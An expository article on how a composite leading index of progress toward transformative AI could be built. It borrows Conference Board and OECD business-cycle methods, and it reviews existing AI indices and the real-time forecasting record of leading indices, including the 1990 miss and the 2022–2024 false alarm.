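# Building a composite leading index of progress toward transformative AI

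## What a leading index of AI progress would be

A composite leading index combines several measurements, by a stated rule, into one series that should change direction or pace before a particular event. Economists have compiled such indices for decades to get early warning of recessions. A similar index for artificial intelligence (AI) could combine figures on computing power, test scores, the economy and research, and might show progress speeding up or slowing down before the effects became plain in daily life.

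### Indicators and their timing

An indicator is a quantitative or qualitative measure, derived from a series of observed facts, that shows where something stands or which way it is moving. The monthly unemployment rate is one example. This definition is close to the one in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A composite indicator combines several indicators into one number according to an underlying model. To calculate gross domestic product (GDP), for example, statisticians add up the goods and services a country produces, using relative prices as weights. Few other composite indicators have weights so well grounded in theory, and statisticians still disagree about whether to add unlike things together at all.

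Economists also sort series by their timing. A leading series turns before the economy does. Building permits are the usual example, since builders apply for them months before construction starts. A coincident series, such as the number of people on payrolls, moves with the economy. A lagging series turns after the economy does. For example, the average length of unemployment often keeps rising well into a recovery, because employers are slow to hire the people who have been out of work longest.

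Every leading index needs a target, the event or series that its builder wants to predict. For business cycles, the target is a turning point, a peak or trough in economic activity. The frontier of AI, meaning the best model or the best score at a given date, has no troughs, because a record stands until some model beats it. The nearest equivalent to a turning point is therefore a lasting change in the pace of progress. The lead time is the interval between the index's signal and the turning point, and a false alarm is a signal that no turning point follows. A coincident index moves at the same time as its target, so it offers no lead time, but it can still be useful for showing current conditions when official statistics come out months late.

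### Transformative AI and four families of indicator

A leading index of AI progress would aim to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses this idea, which concerns change in society, alongside definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that concern what a system can do, such as OpenAI's 2018 wording about outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, adds that the transformation must be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and take far less time. A model could beat human experts on every written test while GDP growth stayed the same, so an index that correctly predicted test scores could still predict the economic transformation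 years too early.

The data for an index fall into four groups. Compute covers the calculations that go into training and running models, and the chips and data centres that perform them. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Economic data include investment, adoption, productivity and employment. Research output covers papers, patents and new models, and more recently the speed of AI research itself and the share of it that AI systems carry out. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda from 2020, listed much the same candidates but left open which would prove most useful.

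Some of these should plausibly move before others. A company has to obtain chips before it can train a model on them, the model has to exist before anyone can test it, and customers have to adopt it before it can affect productivity statistics. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argues for monitoring inputs for this reason, since growth in compute or dataset size may sometimes give an earlier warning than performance scores or the monitoring of deployed systems. In computer vision, for example, companies went from training on millions of images to training on billions.

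This causal order does not guarantee a usable lead, however. Companies can build data centres that yield less than they expected, and better methods can bring progress without any growth in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. An index that tracked only compute could therefore miss a good deal of progress.

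An index would be useful mainly for early warning. In Epoch AI's tests on simulated data, its capability score could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Detection may be harder with real data, but even a few months' warning would give governments and companies some time to respond. *Canaries in Technology Mines* seeks early warning by having experts name AI milestones and map which ones underpin several others. An index would also give people who disagree about AI a common measure to argue over. Laws and company safety policies could specify in advance an index level at which audits or a slowdown must begin. The index would need to be most reliable for this last use, because false alarms and missed turning points would both do harm.

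### The order of work

The OECD handbook divides the construction of a composite indicator into ten steps. The builder begins with a theoretical framework, which defines what is to be measured and its parts, and then selects data for their soundness and relevance. The third step is imputation, which fills in missing values, and the fourth is multivariate analysis, which examines how the indicators vary together. The fifth step, normalisation, converts indicators with different units to a common scale, and the sixth, weighting and aggregation, combines them into one number. At the sixth step the builder also decides whether a high value on one indicator can compensate for a low value on another. The seventh step, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, shows how much the result depends on these choices. In the last three steps, the builder returns to the data to find out which indicators drive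 the total, compares the composite with other published measures, and chooses how to present it.

The OECD wrote these steps for ranking countries, usually at a single date. Its running example scores 23 countries on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which uses eight indicators such as patents per head, telephones and years of schooling. A leading index follows one thing through time. The contrast is easy to see in symbols. If *I* is the normalised value of an indicator *q* and *w* is its weight, the simplest country composite is a weighted sum for each country *c*:

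CI(*c*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × *I*(*q*, *c*)

The simplest leading index is a weighted sum for each date *t*:

CI(*t*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × *I*(*q*, *t*)

The change from *c* to *t* causes much of the difficulty. Each month's value of a series starts from roughly where the last one ended, so sixty months of data hold far less independent evidence than sixty separate cases would. Any two series that both rise steadily will correlate, even if they are unrelated. A leading index also has to get its lead time right, a problem that a ranking at one date doesn't have. The OECD left "composite leading indicators" out of the handbook because they rest on "statistical and econometric approaches quite different" from the rest, and it listed the time dimension as a subject for later versions. An AI index can therefore follow the ten steps in order, but it has to take its treatment of time from business-cycle practice.

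A leading index can include an input such as compute if it moves early, provided that nobody reads the total as a measure of how capable AI is. This departs from the handbook's advice, in which the OECD complains that composites too often mix inputs with outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the aim is to measure innovation performance, only the products belong in the index.

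### Existing indices and dashboards

The best-known candidate, the AI Index, is a yearly collection of statistics and an index mainly in name. When a Stanford-led group launched it in 2017, Stanford News's *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* likened it to GDP and the S&P 500. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, said that people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI and needed a "fact-based measuring stick". The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has nine chapters, running from research and development to public opinion. It includes all four families of indicator but doesn't combine them into a single figure. The report's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, wrote that the data "does not point in a single direction", which is a fair reason not to combine it. An annual report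 would also be slow for this purpose. METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled human time that AI agents complete with 50% success, has been doubling every 129 days. At that rate, it doubles nearly three times between editions.

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) did once try a single number, an "exploratory measure" called the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined trends across academia and industry to quantify the liveliness of the field. VentureBeat (2017) noted that it was one of only two series in the report to show a slight decline, the other being venture capital investment in AI. One small decline is weak evidence, but Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, that same year, and a measure of activity could not capture that advance. The AI Index (2018) repeated the exercise. In the AI Index (2019), the name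 instead referred to the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compared 28 countries on 34 indicators.

Most AI indices compare countries. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* examined nine and found that seven produce an overall score, in every case for countries. Several of the seven measure readiness more than progress. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for instance, covers 174 countries and includes fixed telephone lines and postal reliability among its indicators. Dubey and Chakraborty's newer AI Composite Index also compares countries, combining innovation, investment and structural readiness. Rankings like these cannot serve as a leading index, because if AI progress doubled its pace everywhere at once, no country would move up or down.

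The current version of the Vibrancy Tool is broader than most. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) places it in the literature on composite indicators. By Puerta Pereira's count, the tool uses 42 indicators for 36 countries. They include supercomputing capacity, private investment, and papers and patents, so the tool covers three of the four families, but it has no benchmark scores.

The most developed composite of AI benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The frontier score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The ECI tracks capability over time and is the closest published measure to a coincident index of AI capability, but it includes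 no data on compute, the economy or research.

Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a public dashboard, described a rival index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as an average of ten benchmarks in four weighted groups. Globaia dropped the index in November 2026. Its fifth version had re-scored only the newest models, so the record since 2023 was no longer continuous. Such breaks are a concern for anyone following AI over several years.

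Globaia now shows the ECI, METR's time horizon, training compute, job postings that mention AI skills, and the share of AI research work that AI performs at one laboratory. These cover all four families, but readers must combine them themselves. The dashboard also gives two inconsistent figures for the growth of training compute since 2020: five-fold a year in one place, and a doubling every nine months, or about two and a half times a year, in another.

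The economic side has a more rigorous dashboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators in June, and its Transformation Tracker grades each of twelve series against a range simulated from that series' behaviour before 2020. As of July 1, 2026, six series gave neutral evidence of a transformation, four mild and two strong. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private fixed assets. Both were continuing long upward trends, which the method counts as evidence, and neither signals a new acceleration. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators", so the tracker's series are coincident by design.

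A few projects publish a single number about the future of AI, based largely on judgement. The forecasting platform Metaculus turns forecasts on a set of questions into a weighted average between -100 and 100. For its index of readiness for AGI, workshop participants each had ten points to distribute among the questions, and Metaculus says that weights may even be "vibes-based". Metaculus has since added an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions about how quickly society will take up AI through 2030. Such an index moves when forecasters change their minds, which could happen early, but it misses whatever they have overlooked.

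The *AI Safety Clock*, published by the Swiss business school IMD, stood at 29 minutes to midnight when it was first released and now stands at 18. It represents the risk from uncontrolled AGI, so stricter regulation can move it back even as the technology advances. IMD says it is not trying to make a prediction. The Singularity Index, published by *Frontier Watch*, combines capability data with expert opinion to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has covered. Its publisher, a company that sells a paid version, describes the current reading as preliminary and admits that the end point is not precisely defined.

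As of December 2026, no published index appears to combine compute, benchmarks, economic data and research output in a single time series. This is probably partly because the data are new. Epoch AI published the method behind the ECI only in 2025, the Stanford economic indicators date from June 2026, and in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its monthly figures on how much of its own research AI performs.

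## How business-cycle leading indices are calculated

### Choosing the indicators

Leading indices grew out of work at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) examined 487 monthly or quarterly series and kept 71 that had turned consistently around the start of past recoveries.

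They had to date the recoveries before they could compare any series with them. They took tentative dates from trade and financial periodicals, checked these against the months in which individual series had turned, and revised them. This gave them 20 business cycles between 1855 and 1933, with contractions that lasted from 8 to 65 months. Where a peak or trough was doubtful, they generally chose the later date, and they acknowledged that this made leads more numerous than lags. Dating accelerations in AI progress carries the same risk, because dating an acceleration too late makes every indicator look earlier than it was.

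Mitchell and Burns then described an ideal indicator. It would cover at least half a century and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. It would rise and fall smoothly, with swings large enough to recognise, and its link to general business activity would give some confidence that the pattern would continue. No series met all these conditions, so they settled for rough consistency. All but a few of the 71 series had either led at least two-thirds of the recoveries in their data, lagged at least two-thirds, or turned within three months of at least two-thirds. Since even the best series sometimes failed, they thought it unsafe to rely on one or a few. This is still the main argument for a composite, although they did not calculate one. They also did not regard their list as a forecasting machine.

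The Conference Board, a nonprofit business research group, made the standards more explicit in its 2001 *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, which gives six tests. A series must follow the business cycle closely, and it must lead, coincide or lag consistently. Its timing must make economic sense, because anyone who searches through hundreds of series will find some that led past recessions by chance. The data must be statistically reliable, the monthly movements must not be too erratic, and publication must be prompt, which rules out every quarterly series. The OECD, which also compiles leading indicators, prefers series that statistical offices revise little, because a lead that appears only in revised figures would have been no use at the time.

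The first short list of leading indicators, from 1938, included the average working week, stock prices, building contracts and inner tube production. In 1950 the NBER economist Geoffrey Moore dropped inner tubes and four other narrow series, and added new orders for durable goods and new incorporations of businesses. By 1996 economists had produced seven such lists. Philip Klein, writing for the Conference Board, argued that nearly all the changes reflected better data, and that the order in which parts of the economy turn had hardly changed. For example, building permits replaced building contracts because they come earlier. The next big revision, in 2012, fits his argument less well. According to *Calculating the Composite Indexes*, the Conference Board replaced three of its index's ten components to reflect structural changes in the American economy, and removed the money supply from the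 index for 1990 onwards. AI indicators will probably need replacing sooner, because models often reach the top of a benchmark within a few years.

### The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index

The US Department of Commerce began publishing composite indices in the late 1960s and handed the work to the Conference Board in 1995. The best known, the Leading Economic Index, has ten components. The table gives a reason why each component should lead the business cycle and the factor by which the Conference Board (2022) multiplied that component's monthly figure.

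| Component | Why it should lead | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | Employers change hours before they hire or lay off | 0.2373 |
| Initial claims for unemployment insurance (inverted) | New claims respond to business conditions sooner than total unemployment | 0.0140 |
| New orders for consumer goods and materials | Orders come before production | 0.0779 |
| ISM New Orders Index, a survey of purchasing managers | Orders come before production | 0.1702 |
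| New orders for nondefense capital goods, excluding aircraft | Firms order equipment before they expand | 0.0459 |
| Building permits for new private housing | Builders need permits before they start work | 0.0307 |
| S&P 500 stock prices | Prices reflect investors' expectations and interest rates | 0.0419 |
| Leading Credit Index (inverted) | Tight credit holds back later spending | 0.0991 |
| 10-year Treasury bond rate less the federal funds rate | A low or negative spread suggests tight monetary policy | 0.1247 |
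| Consumer expectations for business conditions | Households that expect hard times spend less | 0.1583 |

The calculation starts with the change in each component since the previous month. If *X*(*q*, *t*) is the value of component *q* in month *t*, its symmetric percentage change is

*x*(*q*, *t*) = 200 × [*X*(*q*, *t*) − *X*(*q*, *t* − 1)] / [*X*(*q*, *t*) + *X*(*q*, *t* − 1)]

The symmetric formula expresses the change between two months as a percentage of their average. An ordinary percentage change uses the first month alone, so a rise from 40 to 80 counts as 100% and the fall back to 40 as only 50%. The symmetric formula gives 66.7% in both directions. An early NBER paper, *Technical Notes on Amplitude-Adjusted General Indexes, Adjusted Rates of Change*, recommends a modified formula for this reason. In an example from the Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes*, the average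 factory week shortens from 41.8 to 41.4 hours, a symmetric change of −0.96%. The result cannot exceed 200%, so a tenfold jump comes out as 164% and a hundredfold jump as 196%. This limit is harmless for working hours, but it would hide most of the difference between large and very large increases in AI training compute.

The Conference Board treats some components differently. For an interest rate, or a series that is already a percentage change, it takes the simple difference between the two months. For the interest rate spread, it uses the level, so a negative spread lowers the index every month it persists. It also uses the level of the ISM survey, after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

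Next comes the scaling. Initial claims jump about far more than working hours do, and in a plain average they would drown out the rest. One early solution was to count how many series were rising and ignore the size of the changes, as Moore (1961), in *An Amplitude Adjustment for the Leading Indicators*, explains. The Conference Board keeps the sizes but divides by volatility. If *s*(*q*) is the standard deviation of component *q*'s monthly changes, its factor is

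*w*(*q*) = [1 / *s*(*q*)] / Σ [1 / *s*(*q*)]

The sum runs over all the components, so the factors add up to one. The growth of the index in month *t*, before any adjustment for trend, is then

*g*(*t*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × *x*(*q*, *t*)

Suppose an index has only two components. In one month the first falls by 0.2% and the second by 1.5%, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 3. The inverses of the standard deviations are 2 and 0.333, and dividing each by their sum, 2.333, gives factors of 0.857 and 0.143. The first component contributes 0.857 × −0.2 = −0.171 and the second 0.143 × −1.5 = −0.214, for a total of about −0.39%. A simple average of the two changes would have been −0.85%, with nearly nine-tenths of it due to the second component. After scaling, the second component accounts for a little over half, because it fell by half its standard deviation while the first fell by two-fifths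 of its own.

A large factor therefore means that a series varies little, not that it is a better predictor. With the 2022 factors, a 1% change in working hours moves the index as much as a 17% change in initial claims. With the 2001 factors, it moved the index as much as a change of about 8% in claims. The difference probably comes from the spring of 2020, when pandemic layoffs raised claims to many times their usual level, because the Conference Board measured volatility over a period that ran to the end of that year. A few extreme months can thus halve a component's influence for years. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson proposed using a factor model instead, which estimates weights from the movements that the series share.

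The next step adjusts the trend. The Conference Board adds a constant to each month's growth, so that the leading index grows as fast in the long run as its coincident index, which combines payroll employment, income, sales and industrial production:

*a* = (average monthly growth of the coincident index) − (average monthly growth of the leading index)

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *a*

If the coincident index had grown by 0.15% a month on average and the two-component index by 0.05%, the constant would be 0.10 and the month's fall would shrink from 0.39% to 0.29%. The Conference Board introduced this adjustment in 2005 to make the index easier to interpret. As a side effect, the constant can turn a small rise into a small fall and so move the date of a peak, though it cannot change which months are stronger than others.

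Finally, the monthly growth rates accumulate into an index level *L*, by a formula that reverses the symmetric percentage change:

*L*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − 1) × [200 + *g*′(*t*)] / [200 − *g*′(*t*)]

In the example, an index that stood at 100 would fall to 99.7. The real index starts from 100 in January 1959, and the Conference Board then multiplies the whole series by a constant so that it averages 100 over 2016. The Conference Board (2026) put it at 99.5 in August 2026, down 0.1% from July.

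Some figures arrive too late for the monthly release. Since 2001 the Conference Board has estimated them with an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values. This lets it publish at least two weeks sooner. In January 2026, for example, it estimated building permits for November 2025 this way (Conference Board, 2026). Such estimates usually miss sudden turns. Each release revises only the latest six months, but once a year the Conference Board recalculates the factors and the entire history. The index as charted today therefore differs from the one forecasters saw, so a fair test of it needs real-time data, meaning the figures available at the time.

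### The OECD's composite leading indicators

The OECD compiles its composite leading indicators to predict growth cycles rather than business cycles. A business cycle is a rise and fall in the level of economic activity, whereas a growth cycle is a rise and fall in its deviation from the long-term trend, a distinction the Conference Board (2022) also draws. If an economy that normally grows by 3% a year slows to 1%, it has passed a growth-cycle peak even though output is still rising. Growth-cycle peaks tend to come earlier than business-cycle peaks, and they are more frequent because many slowdowns end without a recession.

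To measure deviations from a trend, the OECD first has to estimate one, both for the target and for every candidate indicator. The target was industrial production until 2012 and has been GDP since then. The OECD has used the Hodrick–Prescott filter since 2008. For a series *y*(*t*), the filter finds the trend *T*(*t*) that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ [*y*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)]² + λ Σ {[*T*(*t* + 1) − *T*(*t*)] − [*T*(*t*) − *T*(*t* − 1)]}²

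The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The constant λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and when λ is very large, the trend becomes a straight line. The OECD runs the filter twice, once to remove movements that take longer than about 120 months and once to smooth away those shorter than about 12 months. The remainder is the cycle, *c*(*q*, *t*). Its latest values are the least reliable because there is no later data to help estimate the trend.

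The OECD chooses its components partly by comparing their turning points with the target's, and partly by cross-correlation. Cross-correlation means correlating an indicator's cycle with the target's cycle *k* months later, for a range of values of *k*. The *k* that gives the highest correlation is an estimate of the indicator's lead time.

The remaining steps put the chosen cycles on a common scale and average them. If *m*(*q*) is the mean of a component's cycle and *d*(*q*) is its mean absolute deviation, the average distance from that mean, the normalised value is

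*N*(*q*, *t*) = 100 + [*c*(*q*, *t*) − *m*(*q*)] / *d*(*q*)

With *n* components, the composite is

CLI(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *N*(*q*, *t*)

The OECD then rescales the result so that its swings are about as large as the target's. A value of 100 means the composite is at its long-term trend. The OECD gives its components equal weights, but dividing by *d*(*q*) has much the same effect as the Conference Board's factors. The main difference is in how the two indices treat the trend. Steady growth raises a country's Leading Economic Index but leaves its OECD composite near 100.

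### Where AI data differ

Both methods depend on monthly data, but much of the data on AI is annual or irregular. If a builder filled in monthly values between annual investment figures by assuming the same percentage growth each month, the series would have no volatility within a year and very little over several years. The Conference Board's formula would then give it one of the largest factors in the index, although it contained the least monthly information. Percentage changes are also meaningless on the arbitrary scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a builder could take simple differences, as the Conference Board does for interest rates.

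The record of AI progress is also short. The Conference Board's 2022 factors rest on about thirty years of monthly changes, and Mitchell and Burns had 20 business cycles. The period since GPT-4's release is shorter than the contraction of the 1870s. With only one or two accelerations on record, a rule such as requiring an indicator to lead at two-thirds of past turning points can hardly separate a good indicator from a lucky one. The choice of components therefore has to rely more on economic reasoning for AI than it does for recessions.

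The last difference is that economic activity can fall and the AI frontier cannot, so a rule for spotting peaks and troughs in the level would not find any. The OECD's approach looks more suitable, since a deviation from trend can fall while the series is rising. However, a filter that separates out movements longer than ten years needs more history than most AI series have. It also assumes that the economy will return to its trend, an assumption that would fail if the pace of AI progress changed permanently. If progress permanently doubled in speed, the estimated trend would gradually steepen to match the data, and the deviation would shrink towards zero even though the faster progress continued.

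## How well leading indices have predicted recessions

Leading indices have given early warning of some recessions, but their record looks much better in hindsight than it did at the time. In revised figures, the Conference Board's index turns about seven months before the economy does, but the results in real-time data are mixed. A carefully built experimental index missed the 1990 recession, and in 2023 and 2024 the Conference Board's rule signalled a recession that did not come.

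### The Conference Board's recession rule

The index sometimes falls when no recession follows, so forecasters have to decide how large a fall counts as a signal. One traditional rule of thumb was to expect a recession after three monthly declines in a row. Simple rules like this were still popular when *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?* (Filardo 1999) compared them with four more formal models.

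The Conference Board's present rule takes account of how long a fall has lasted, how deep it is and how many components share in it. If *L*(*t*) is the index in month *t* and *D*(*t*) is its six-month diffusion index, the rule as the Conference Board stated it in January 2026 gives a signal when

100 × {[*L*(*t*) / *L*(*t* − 6)]² − 1} < −4.3 and *D*(*t*) ≤ 50

The diffusion index runs from 0 to 100, and a value below 50 means that most components have weakened. Requiring a value below 50 keeps a single event, such as a stock market crash, from triggering the signal alone. Squaring the six-month ratio converts it to an annual rate, so the threshold of −4.3% means a fall of about 2.2% in six months.

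The threshold moved from −4.2% in the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023), which describes it as a median, to −4.4% a year later. The Conference Board presumably recalculates it from the falls around past recessions. If so, the rule's success in those recessions is partly a result of how the Conference Board set the threshold.

The claimed lead of about seven months applies to turning points in the index, and the rule gives much less notice. Suppose the index has been rising by 0.2% a month, peaks seven months before the economy does, and then falls by 0.5% a month. After four months of decline it is about 1.6% below its level six months earlier, which is too small a fall to trigger a signal. After five months it is 2.3% below, and the rule gives a signal if diffusion is also low. The Conference Board publishes each month's figure about three weeks after the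 month ends, so the signal would come little more than a month before the economy peaks. In its October 2024 release, the Conference Board said a signal means that a recession is "likely imminent or underway", which is a weaker claim than a seven-month lead.

### Tests with the data of the time

Earlier studies had tested the index in two main ways. Some economists fitted a forecasting equation to the whole period and measured how closely it matched the same data. Others used a stricter test, fitting the equation to part of the data and using it to forecast the rest. Neither test used real-time data.

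Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated the forecasts with the figures available at the time to test whether the index improved on forecasts made from past industrial production alone. They used monthly editions of the data from the 1970s and 1980s. For each edition, they fitted an equation relating the index to industrial production and used it to forecast production.

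The index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production with revised data, but not with real-time data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim, two economists at the Conference Board, call the paper important and describe its result the same way.

Two kinds of revision can make a leading index appear to have warned of a recession when the figures published at the time did not. Statistical offices correct the component figures for months or years after first publishing them. The index's compilers also replace components that have performed badly, then recalculate the index back through the recessions in which the old components failed.

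Until the Conference Board began estimating figures that had not yet been published in 2001, the index also left out the latest data for the series published soonest. This omission probably caused many of its forecast errors. Later results are better. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) finds that the index had significant real-time power to predict the growth of industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. It also criticises a common test that combines real-time figures for the index with final figures for past production, which is unfair to the index because the final figures include corrections that no forecaster had at the time.

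Andrew Filardo reported in 2002 that certain rules and probability models for predicting recessions from the index had recently performed well, even with real-time data. Testing recessions separately matters because a study of production growth covers every month, and most months are not near a turning point. An index could therefore predict ordinary months slightly better than other methods and still miss every recession.

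### The recession of 1990

The best-documented failure is an index that James Stock and Mark Watson built in 1989, using more advanced statistics than the official index. They chose seven leading indicators from a list of 55, using data from January 1959 to September 1988. They published the results every month from May 1989, so nobody could adjust the record afterwards. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) explains how the index worked and why it failed.

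The model first estimates the state of the economy from four coincident series: industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked. It then uses the leading indicators to forecast that state, and simulates at least 2,000 possible paths. A path counts as a recession if growth stays below a threshold for six months in a row, or for seven months out of nine. The probability of a recession six months ahead is the share of paths that count as recessions, after excluding those that fit neither a recession nor an expansion.

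The model did well on the data used to build it. Of the 251 forecasts that put the probability of a recession below 25%, only four were for months that turned out to be in one. Of the 32 forecasts that put it at 75% or more, 25 were right. The first real-time results were even better. The probability rose to 32% in March 1989, when interest rates were high, and then fell as the economy kept growing. Until April 1990, the errors in the growth forecasts were about half as large as before publication.

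The economy peaked in July 1990. With data through June, the model gave a probability of only 5% for a recession in the following months, and its six-month forecast never reached 20% that year. In August it predicted that activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%. The model's estimate of the chance that a recession had already begun was 28% with October's data and rose to 80% with November's, four months after the peak.

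Stock and Watson examined possible causes of the failure, including data revisions. Some revisions were large. For instance, October's change in personal income was first estimated at an annual rate of −8.2%, then revised to −13.0% by the January release. But using the revised data typically changed the index's growth forecast by less than 0.4 percentage points, partly because interest rates and exchange rates are not revised. The official index had performed poorly on real-time data in Diebold and Rudebusch's test, but data revisions do not explain this failure.

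The definition of a recession made little difference either. A much looser definition would have raised September's probability only from 3% to 13%. A simple index that weighted the same seven indicators equally did about as well as the full model on forecasts made from May to August 1990, so the model was not too complicated for its data. The simple index had a typical error (a root mean square, which counts large errors heavily) of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the full model.

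The remaining explanation for the index's failure was the choice of indicators. Two of the seven were interest rate spreads, including the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, the ten-year Treasury rate had been 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points below the one-year rate. In July 1990 it was 0.4 points above. Stock and Watson suggest that the earlier recessions had followed tight monetary policy, which interest rates reflect, whereas the 1990 recession came with a collapse in confidence and the threat of war in the Persian Gulf. In a published comment on the paper, the econometrician Kenneth Wallis pointed out that, before the index failed, other economists had questioned its dependence on interest rates.

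Adding more indicators would not have been enough, because a composite protects against the failure of one component, and in 1990 nearly all of them failed together. Stock and Watson also averaged forecasts from 41 indicators with equal weights, and the typical error for the same months was 7.4 points, compared with 7.6 for predicting average growth every time.

### Financial indicators since 1990

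The yield curve is an obvious alternative to a composite index because it is a single number, available daily and never revised. The economists Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin concluded in 1998 that selected financial variables deserved more attention than the composite. In Stock and Watson's results, a forecast based on the yield curve and recent growth had a typical error of 1.2 points from October 1988 to April 1990, compared with 1.4 for their full index. But over the next four months, the yield-curve forecast's error was 8.0 points, slightly worse than the index's.

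Financial indicators did better in the next recession, which began in March 2001. Professional forecasters found it hard to predict, but *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) reports that stock prices, interest rate spreads and unemployment claims gave some warning of weaker growth. Recessions have different causes, so the best indicator of one may be useless in the next. An economist who had dropped the yield curve because of its performance in 1990 would have lost one of the few useful indicators in 2001.

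The Conference Board kept stock prices and the interest rate spread in its Leading Economic Index and added the Leading Credit Index in 2012. *Using financial indicators to predict turning points in the business cycle* (Levanon and colleagues, 2015) examines the use of such indicators in the index. There was a good economic reason to add the credit component, because credit had been central to the recession of 2007 to 2009. But the Conference Board added it after that recession, so the revised index's signal for 2007 does not count as a successful forecast. The 2020 recession was not a fair test either, because a pandemic caused it. The next serious test began in 2022.

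### The false alarm of 2022 to 2024

By August 2023 the Leading Economic Index had fallen every month for nearly a year and a half. It stood at 105.4, after falling by 3.9% in the six months to February and another 3.8% in the six months to August. The second fall is an annual rate of about −7.5%, far past the threshold. The Conference Board blamed weak new orders, falling consumer expectations, high interest rates and tight credit. It expected a "brief but mild contraction", with GDP growth slowing from 2.2% in 2023 to 0.8% in 2024.

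The coincident index, by contrast, had risen by 0.8% in the six months to August 2023, and all four of its components rose that month. It rose by another 0.5% in the next six months and 0.9% in the six months after that.

The leading index kept falling and reached 99.7 in September 2024, roughly an eighth below the level of about 114 that the earlier figures imply for August 2022. It had fallen 2.6% in the latest six months, or about 5.1% at an annual rate, which was enough to signal a recession again. This time the Conference Board did not endorse the signal. It reported the signal in the heading above the chart but added that "the economy may only slow ahead", and it predicted moderate growth in the accompanying statement. It also dropped the word "reliable", which it had used to describe the rule in its 2023 release, from its explanation of the chart.

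During a global manufacturing slump in September 2024, factory orders pulled the index down the most. Four of the ten components measure manufacturers' orders or working hours, so a weak factory sector can lower the index while services keep growing. The yield curve, which had given no warning of the 1990 recession, also contributed to the false warning of a recession in 2024 because it was still inverted, meaning that long-term rates were below short-term ones.

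The signal had ended by late 2025. The index did not meet the rule's conditions in October or November, and it fell only 1.2% in the six months to November, to 97.9. The Conference Board still expected the economy to slow in 2026, although GDP had grown at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025.

The index has hardly moved in 2026. The Conference Board (2026) reported a second monthly rise in May, to 99.3. Part of the difference from November's 97.9 may come from the yearly recalculation, which the Conference Board had moved to June. The index slipped in June, but the Conference Board still raised its forecast for 2026 GDP growth (Randall, 2026, *Is a weakening consumer enough to derail the US economy in 2026?*). The index rose in July, fell slightly in August and was flat in September (dpa-AFX, 2026, *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September*), then slipped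 again in October (BFM Bourse, *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre*).

Other evidence gives little sign of a recession. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in October* (2026) found all four gauges in their normal range, including the yield curve, which was positive again. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). Employment was the weak point earlier in the year, but Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) shows all three main measures rising by November.

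The NBER committee that sets official recession dates does not appear to have dated any recession since the one in early 2020. It usually announces a turning point six to eighteen months after the event, so by now it would almost certainly have announced a recession that began in 2023 or 2024. The August 2023 signal was a false alarm, since the claimed lead was about seven months and more than three years have passed.

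### Choosing components after the event

The table brings together the main results.

| Event | Index or indicators | Data | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recessions between 1962 and 1988 | Stock and Watson's experimental index | Revised, and used to build the model | 25 of 32 high-probability forecasts correct | Six months, by design |
| Industrial production, 1970s and 1980s | Official leading index, tested by Diebold and Rudebusch | Real-time | No improvement, despite a substantial one in revised data | None |
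| Peak of July 1990 | Stock and Watson's experimental index | Real-time | Missed | Recognised four months late |
| Peak of July 1990 | Index that Stock and Watson assembled afterwards | Revised | Probability of 84% in July | Signal in the month of the peak |
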